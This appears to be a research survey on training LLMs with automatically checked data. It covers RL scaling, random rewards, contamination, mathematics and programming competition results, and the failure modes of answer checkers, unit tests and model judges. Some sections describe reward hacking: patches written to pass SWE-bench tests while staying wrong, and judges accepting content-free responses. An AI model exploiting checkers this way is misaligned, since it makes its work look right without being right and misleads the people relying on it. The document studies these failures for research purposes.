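R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point of 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Three successive doublings of the computation then raise the pass rate to 46.7%, 52% and 55.6%, so each doubling adds less than the one before.

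*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that the experiments behind this law used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The size of the starting model had the largest effect. A large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation.

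Most developers cannot afford to train until the curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computation adds the same amount. Both fit the observed part of training almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the observed computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. In the example above, the simpler law would predict 60% after the third doubling instead of 55.6%, and the gap would keep growing. A good fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence of where the gains will end.

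### Gains from random rewards

The 40-point jump on MATH-500 is also partly due to a weak baseline. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples in the prompt, and they note that base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses without them. Part of what the model learns from reinforcement learning is where to put its answer. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when the checker accepted a correct answer in any box in the response.

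*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that were unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, these raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so only about 8 of the 29 points depended on the checker being right. This is surprising because a random reward pushes the model in no particular direction on average.

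One explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could exactly complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the beginning, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that training with incorrect rewards had activated memorized answers in Qwen models, but found no such signs in Llama or OLMo models.

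Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a competing view that the gains come from details of the training algorithm and the evaluation. In the experiments behind that view, random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. The dispute is still open, but either way, a large gain by a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 is weak evidence of better reasoning unless the researchers also tried random rewards or tested on fresh problems.

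### The case that training only sharpens

In the table above, pass@1 on the held-out problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but base models caught up or overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that training makes the model find solutions it could already produce more often, but does not give it new ones.

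Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on 64% of problems. The researchers removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful attempts at the hardest of these. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Results were similar for code, where guesses rarely pass the tests. In a published list covering 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

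Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base models' successes, although people checked only a few dozen problems. Another analysis, of only two problems, showed that the base model would readily have written the trained model's solutions. The losses at large k also depend on how long training lasts. At the first measurement, all six algorithms had produced models with a higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, and three had done so on the held-out problems. The clear decline came later, when pass@1 had nearly stopped improving.

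Later work supports the main finding. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared several trained models with their base models and found that the trained models had lost correct solutions to more questions than they had gained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But it also found a modest improvement in reasoning itself with longer training.

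### Problems that the base model never solved

The evidence for new ability comes largely from other kinds of tasks. ProRL (2025) reported that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on a game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of problems, the program had to accept every tape that contained a given sequence of colors.

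Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems in this family, which implies an average pass rate below about 0.03%. Plain GRPO could not improve on this, because every attempt got the same reward of zero. For about 100 steps, the team rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. Under 1% of programs did so for about 450 more steps. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

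This is strong but narrow evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure the model could not previously carry out. It is narrow because one strategy solves the whole family of problems, and because partial credit gives the model information that a right-or-wrong check does not. In a related test with simulated bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

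Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary mathematics training gives a model new abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set and made 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks. The final model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had never solved, but it failed on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a problem's pass rate stays the same, a single success is equally likely to fall in either set of attempts, but the chance that five successes all fall in the later set is only 3%. Counting only problems with at least five successes in one set and none in the other leaves 3 gains and 32 losses. Among so many problems, chance could still produce a few such gains, so this experiment provides little firm evidence of new ability but solid evidence of losses. The result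 comes from one model and one training run.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A base model may already solve 70% to 96% of competition mathematics problems within 256 attempts, which leaves little for training to add, but it may solve almost no invented puzzles. The two sides also define new ability differently. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the full solution is new for practical purposes because the model almost never completed it before.

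*Select and Improve* (2026) shows a limit to this kind of growth. Its experiments taught models to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forward from the start, backward from the goal, or either way at random. Reinforcement learning then helped the models apply their method to longer problems. Models that knew only one method stopped improving at about 50% to 60%, because practice never led them to invent the other. The model that knew both learned which one suited each type of problem and did better.

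Imitating a stronger model adds solutions more dependably. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. The largest gains from checked code data, such as rStar-Coder's, also came from imitating a stronger model, so they are weak evidence of what a model can learn from its own attempts.

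### The loss of diversity and how to limit it

Training on successes favors solutions that are already common. Suppose a model solves a problem by a standard method in 30% of attempts and by an unusual one in 1%. Eight attempts will usually include the standard method but not the unusual one. Training reinforces what appears, so the unusual method becomes rarer, even though it may be the only one that works on another problem.

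Chen and colleagues argue that most updates in standard training can only harm pass@256. If a problem has a pass rate of one in eight, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

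Stopping early is therefore a simple remedy. The team also tried giving most of the weight to problems with no success in eight attempts and ignoring those with four or more. This kept pass@256 at or slightly above the base model's level on three benchmarks and raised it from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. However, pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on all four, for example 37.1% instead of 39.6% on OlympiadBench. Making the trained model's output more random is less effective. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k.

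The problem is not limited to reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues saw pass@1 rise and pass@32 fall in the later stages of both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Goedel-Prover-V2. This matters for a theorem prover, because Lean can pick out the one valid proof among 32 attempts. Their remedy was to average the weights (the learned parameters) of the models before and after training:

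θ_new = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after.

With α at 0.8, averaging the earlier and trained models turns a weight that training moved from 1.0 to 2.0 into 1.8. The team averaged once after fine-tuning, used the result as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and averaged again at the end. Averaging takes almost no compute because it needs no further training. Moving back toward the earlier model lowered pass@1, but pass@32 was highest at an intermediate mixture. The benefit was larger when the prover could correct its proofs using Lean's error messages. In that mode, pass@32 kept rising during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the earlier fine-tuning had included few good examples of corrections.

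### Repeated rounds with an imperfect checker

Model collapse is a more serious risk than lost diversity, and a checker need not be perfect to prevent it. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for a simple case with two possible labels and a linear classifier. Suppose the checker keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The classifier trained on the kept data reaches the best possible accuracy if the generator's accuracy exceeds

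p* = ψ / (φ + ψ),

which is the same as requiring that more than half of the kept labels be correct. A checker that keeps 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones has a p* of 10%. It is good enough for a generator that is right 20% of the time, but not for one that is right 1% of the time.

The threshold is this sharp because the theory treats the wrong labels as random noise, which cancels out in a large enough dataset. Language models often repeat the same mistake, and more data cannot cancel repeated mistakes. Still, in the team's eigenvalue experiment, p* correctly predicted when a retrained model would beat its generator.

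*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a checker with a consistent bias. The model is a linear regression that estimates unknown numbers from data. In each round, the model generates new data from its current estimate, the checker discards points too far from what its own estimate predicts, and the model fits a new estimate to the rest. One round can help, because filtering removes some of the error caused by having little real data. Over many rounds, though, the model's estimate moves toward the checker's, even if the checker's is wrong.

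Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round closes half of the remaining distance to 11, the model's next four estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows toward 1. A model that starts at 14 improves in every round, but its error also approaches 1. A stricter checker makes the model approach the checker's estimate faster, but the model converges to the true value only if the checker is unbiased.

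The team tested the prediction on a small image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a checker trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generated images. Image quality improved quickly for about 15 rounds and then leveled off. On the main measure, where lower is better, the model reached 21.2 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 digits. On a second measure, performance began to worsen after about ten rounds. The checker tended to reject digits that were hard to draw convincingly, so the training data filled up with easy ones.

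The exact results do not apply to language models. The theorem covers linear regression with a fixed checker and training only on the latest round's data, while developers often restart from the base model and mix in human solutions or earlier successes. A language model also has no single number that the checker could shift. In the closest test with text, Yi and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They selected its news summaries by comparing them with reference summaries, and quality improved over 15 rounds. Because the selection used the references directly, the experiment did not test the effect of a biased checker.

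The more useful prediction is qualitative. If a checker's mistakes follow a pattern, the model matches that pattern more closely with each round, and it may get worse even after early progress. An accurate answer key doesn't push final answers toward errors in this way, but it can still reward lucky guesses like those Rao and colleagues found among accepted solutions. A proof checker avoids this error because it tests every step.

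## Competition results from 2021 to 2026 and what they owe to checkers

Most controlled experiments on checked data use small open models. The systems that set competition records are usually far larger, and their developers often say little about their training. A checker can raise a contest score by filtering or rewarding attempts during training, or by helping to select and correct attempts during the contest.

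### Mathematics up to the 2024 Olympiad

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, their best model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 6.9% of the test problems. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, solved 5.2% with a few examples in its prompt. The team had first trained GPT-2 on Khan Academy solutions and about five million problems generated by Mathematica scripts. This data was largely correct by construction, but the model did not learn from its own checked attempts.

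Google's Minerva (2022) was a 540-billion-parameter language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It solved 33.6% of the problems in the MATH benchmark with one answer per problem, and 50.3% when it took the most common of 64 answers. This large early gain came from more and better human text, with no checker in training.

Later models scored higher on MATH. DeepSeek-R1 reached 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025, and DeepSeek described the answer checks that supplied the reward in training. OpenAI's o1 had reached about 95% four months earlier, but OpenAI said only that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning.

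The results that most clearly depended on a checker came from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of the gold threshold, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

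The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two 4.5-hour sessions for all six. The role of checked data is well documented. AlphaProof had learned from its own Lean-checked proofs and disproofs, and during the contest it continued to train on variants of the problems until it found full solutions.

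### Programming contests

Contest programmers submit code to an automatic judge, so a checker is part of the competition. DeepMind's AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2 (2023), ran their programs on the example tests to choose which to submit. They trained on programs written by people, many of which contest judges had already marked as right or wrong.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company prepared o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning on programming problems, then built a procedure that sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and chose which to submit, partly by running them on tests that a model had written. A later model, o3, did better than this system without using the procedure. For some problems, o3 learned to check its solution by also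 writing a simpler, slower program and comparing the two programs' outputs.

| System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | About the level of the median entrant on the site Codeforces | Simulated entry in ten past contests |
| AlphaCode 2 | 43% of problems solved, an estimated 85th percentile | Simulated entry in 12 past contests |
| o1, specialized for the IOI | 213 points, 49th percentile | Ten hours, 50 submissions per problem |
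| o3 | 396 points, above the gold threshold of about 360 | Later run on the same IOI problems, 50 submissions each |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the leading university contest | Five hours |
| OpenAI's models | 12 of 12 at the same finals, where the best human team solved 11 | Five hours |

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the specialized o1 would have scored 362 points, enough for gold. It could already write many of the programs it needed but could not pick them out, which the official judge would have done for it. This is the difference between a high pass@k and a high pass@1, and o3 improved on o1 at least partly by getting better at checking its own work.

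The contribution of checkers to the training is harder to estimate. OpenAI confirms that it used reinforcement learning on programming problems, where execution is the obvious source of reward, but does not describe the tests or the tasks. It disclosed even less about its ICPC entry, though it said it had not trained the models specifically for that contest. Google DeepMind said that Gemini had learned from feedback on its results on very difficult programming problems. This was probably RLVR, but the company gave too little detail to estimate how much it contributed.

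### The 2025 Olympiad and proofs in ordinary language

In 2025 several systems solved five of the six IMO problems. Two of them, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

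ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle wrote their proofs in Lean. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Goedel-Architect* that Seed-Prover needed a dedicated engine for the geometry problem. Seed-Prover finished four problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a fine-tuned proof-search model with tree search and a separate component for informal reasoning.

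| System | What the developer disclosed about checks in training |
|---|---|
| Seed-Prover | Reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward |
| Aristotle | A model fine-tuned to search for proofs that Lean can check |
| Gemini Deep Think | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, and a curated set of good solutions |
| OpenAI's model | General-purpose reinforcement learning, with new methods for tasks that are hard to verify |

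An answer key is of little use for the last two systems, because most IMO problems ask for a proof, and even when there is a final answer, stating it alone earns few points. Something has to judge the argument, and neither company has said what it used for this in training.

DeepSeek published one way this can work in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). It trained a language model to grade proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. Human experts graded an initial set of proofs, and the grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its grade and s the expert's.

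This reward has a loophole. A grader can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it reports, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real. It then trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. For a response in the required format, the reward was

R = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

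If the grader gives a proof 0.5, a generator that also gives it 0.5, with a sound explanation, earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the generator claims full marks instead, its self-assessment scores at most 0.5, and it earns no more than 0.50. This scoring therefore rewards the generator for finding its own mistakes, and rewards it more for fixing them before it answers.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade. DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times, used further model calls to confirm any errors it reported, and gave the proof the lowest grade that had enough support. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

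The resulting model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. The Putnam score took a lot of computation, with at least 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 gradings of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. These results show that a learned checker can be good enough to support training on proofs, at least in contest mathematics. Unlike Lean, however, this method can reward the generator for a persuasive but false argument if the grader and the model that confirms its reports miss the same error.

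### General models overtake the specialized provers

By 2026 the strongest results in Lean no longer came from models built for Lean. Chung and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general open-weight model, to draw up a plan of definitions and lemmas for each theorem. Copies of the model then tried to prove the lemmas separately, and the system revised the plan when some proofs failed. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues asked in *h1* (October 2026) whether such planning was necessary.

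Their program, h1, gives a model a Lean file to edit. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of code. When it submits the file, a separate validator compares the theorem with the original statement and has Lean's kernel recheck the proof. If the validator rejects the file, a language model summarizes what the attempt established and where it failed, and the next round starts from that summary. The loop ends when a proof passes or the budget runs out.

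| System | Model | PutnamBench problems solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Trained for Lean | 13.0% | 184 attempts |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Trained for Lean | 41.5% | 118 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained for Lean | 87.9% | Not comparable |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 70.0% | Up to 1,840 attempts |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | One run, $0.44 |
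| h1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.0% | One run, about $1.08 |
| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | One run, $9.17 |

The result in the last row is 670 problems proved out of 672. GPT-5.5 proved the other two in a later run, with eight attempts at each, after the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the statement of one of them.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, for about $8 per problem. In the faster of two runs, the six proofs took 160 minutes in total, compared with up to three days for a single problem in 2024. As in 2024, the system received the problems already in Lean. Axiom supplied the Lean versions, and its own prover also solved all six. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved all six for about $54 per problem.

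Some of the general models' advantage comes from the loop they run in. Chung and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Lean tools but without their planning system, and it solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts. In one run of h1, it solved 89.0% of the full benchmark. On a different sample of 100 problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 in an earlier simple loop, which rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 69 in h1. Some of the older specialized provers wrote each proof in one go and could make little use of Lean's error messages, which partly explains their low scores.

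Results also depend on persistence. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. It solved 73 when Moalla and colleagues gave that tool their instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1. In the coding tool, the model could stop without having its proof validated or give up after a rejection, whereas h1 always starts another round after a rejection.

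### What this says about Lean corpora

The evidence shows that a developer who wants proofs no longer needs a separate model trained for Lean. But a model may still need to train on a lot of Lean to write it well, so the large collections of machine-written Lean proofs may still be useful.

The general models' developers mostly don't say what they trained on. Mathlib and many of the synthetic collections are public, so the general models may well have learned from them. They may also have had reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which is more open than most, describes training separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, and then training a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek had previously built several generations of Lean provers, and it would be surprising if none of that data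 was used to train its general models. But nobody has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without Lean corpora, which would be needed to determine how much they contributed to the general models' results.

The models may also have seen some of the test problems, since many PutnamBench problems have published solutions. Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure this exposure, but they tested some models on newer contests. GPT-5.2, released before solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition were available, solved all 12 of the competition's problems in h1. GPT-5.6 Sol predates the 2026 IMO. Memorized solutions therefore can't account for the overall result, though they may have raised the PutnamBench scores.

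Specialized training is still useful where cost matters. Among the models compared in h1, Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, which was trained for Lean, was the cheapest way to reach any score up to 72 on the 100-problem Putnam sample. Above 72, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest, and it reached 99. On FATE-X, Leanstral's published score of 34 is lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 43 in h1. Developers have also continued to train specialized models, as *daVinci-Prover* (2026) did in November. Lean corpora now plausibly help mainly as one ingredient of general models and as a way to make small models cheap and competent.

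### From contests to open problems

Success rates are much lower on open problems than on contest problems because open problems aren't known to have a solution of limited length. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 formally stated open problems from a catalog of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The system combines Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lean, the original AlphaProof and a search that ranks and develops partial proofs.

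The nine include two variants of the cataloged problems and two pairs of questions that share a number. One of the harder ones, open since 1996, concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level as N grows, and the system proved that it does not.

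Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the searches on the 344 statements the system failed to settle. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. In both sets, people checked that the solved statements matched the meaning of the original problems.

Afterwards the team gave the nine solved problems to a much simpler agent, in which Gemini worked alone with Lean's feedback. It solved all nine, but cost more than the full system on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did the simple agent with smaller Gemini models. This fits the pattern on PutnamBench, but the full system had already solved all nine problems, so we don't know how the simple agent would have done on all 353. Moalla and colleagues later tried h1 on 236 statements listed as open and settled eight, two of them after correcting the statement. All 16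 of h1's attempts at the base-3 and base-4 problem failed when Lean timed out, so the full system kept an advantage on that problem.

In other cases the checker was used only after a model had found the main idea. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument in January 2026, which Aristotle turned into a Lean proof. The paper calls this the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. *LeanMarathon* (2026), however, dates four autonomous solutions by a Google DeepMind system to December 2025. One of these concerned irrational sums, and the paper on it was later formalized in 8,513 lines of Lean.

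New results came much faster in the second half of 2026. In August, two mathematicians proved Crouzeix's conjecture, a long-open question about matrices. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting the lead they followed, but developed and verified the proof themselves. In September, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Moalla and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged millions of messages. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 articles with new results. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each.

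Many of those articles came with Lean scripts. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, objects to calling the problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians had studied the proofs. The scripts are evidence that a checker was used on the finished results, but not of how much checked data went into training the models that found them.

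## How answer checkers and unit tests go wrong

Training on checked data relies on the checker being right, but every kind of checker makes mistakes. In the studies Gupta and Joshi surveyed, programs that compare an answer with a key usually erred by rejecting correct work, while unit tests and language models used as judges usually erred by accepting wrong work. This pattern has exceptions because the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who wrote it.

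### Answer checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on harder problems. A rule-based checker may not recognize that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", or that 0.5π equals 90°. The checkers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, because these models solve complex problems whose answers are harder to compare.

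Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes of wrong rejections without using any model's answers. The audit rewrites a reference answer without changing its meaning, for example by adding a period, and submits it to the checker, so any rejection must be an error. The results differed widely across the four checkers.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
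|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| A checker that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions that it could not read (52%) |
| The text-based checker from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%) |

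The top two rows show two settings of the same software library, which disagreed on half of the rewrites. Developers could prevent many of these errors by removing stray spaces and punctuation before the comparison. The checker in the third row returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and was right on the rest. It also accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more.

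These percentages are not error rates for training, since models don't produce such rewrites equally often. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined real answers from a model with 7 billion parameters, which answered each of about 250,000 problems four times. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the answers. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The team reviewed 200 of the answers judged correct by hand and confirmed that 199 were.

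That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which is much higher than the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The model wrote about a million answers, so if the checker accepted nearly all the rest, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones. This is similar to the 14% that Huang and colleagues found and the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

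In the TinyV data, correct answers were most often rejected because the answer or the answer key contained ordinary words. Formatting was the next most common cause, followed by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xin did not count rejections of answers with added words or units as errors, which partly explains why whitespace was the most common cause in that audit.

The answer key can also be wrong, and then even a perfect comparison rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are also wrong.

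### Unit tests

A 2023 project called EvalPlus showed how many wrong programs can pass when a benchmark has too few tests. It gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass@k by up to 28.9%. EvalPlus also extended MBPP, a similar set, from about 3 tests per problem to 105.

A program that fails the extra tests may still be correct, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited 2,821 programs that had passed MBPP's original tests during training but failed the extended ones. It verified a bug in about 48% of them but could not establish that the rest were at fault.

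For whole repositories, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model saw the bug report, the tests and the start of the real fix. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. One patch applied its settings only to the file names that appeared in the test. An earlier version of the study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, reported success on 14 tasks, or 28.5%, but Rajan later found that on three of them the only passing "wrong" patches were the real fix.

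The success rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks on average, and on 32.0% without seeing any of the real fix. These figures count any patch that behaves differently from the real fix, so they may include valid alternatives. Sonnet 4's patches differed from the real fix on inputs mentioned in the bug report for 8.2% of tasks, and Sonnet 5.5's did for 21.8%.

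An attack shows which wrong patches the tests would accept, but an agent trying to fix the bug may never write one. Rajan also checked the SWE-smith records used to train a 32-billion-parameter agent. Among 873 patches that had passed the tests and were not copies of the original code, 19.4% gave a different result from the original on a case in the bug report. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym. No person labeled the patches. A second model also reviewed the SWE-smith set, and counting a patch as wrong when either model judged it wrong would raise the rate to 10.5%.

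Tests can also reject correct code, especially when a model writes them. Rajan asked a model for new tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the real fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior. Human-written tests can also be too strict, as in the moto task. According to Rajan, OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found overly strict tests in at least 59.4% of them.

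### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can recognize equivalent answers that a rule would miss, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one such judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%. The rule-based checker in the same comparison had no false positives. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

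Some judges accept responses with no content, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase. Such responses fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time. A model in training can learn to produce them (see "What happens to a model trained against a faulty checker"). Adding more judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey estimated that nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

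### Why the hardest problems yield the dirtiest data

With a given checker, harder problems leave a larger share of wrong solutions in the filtered data, as in the earlier example of 1,000 attempts. Let p be the true pass rate, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted attempt is right:

P(right | accepted) = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

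The table applies this to 1,000 attempts, with an α of 5% and a β of 10%.

| True pass rate | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 0% |

At a pass rate of 1%, removing every false negative would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 65%.

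This causes trouble for methods that sample more solutions to hard problems. If a developer keeps sampling until a problem with a 1% pass rate has 40 accepted solutions, only about six of them will be right. A problem the model can never solve will appear to have a 5% pass rate, so it will look difficult but useful. If the model makes 16 attempts at it, there is a 56% chance that at least one wrong solution will enter the dataset.

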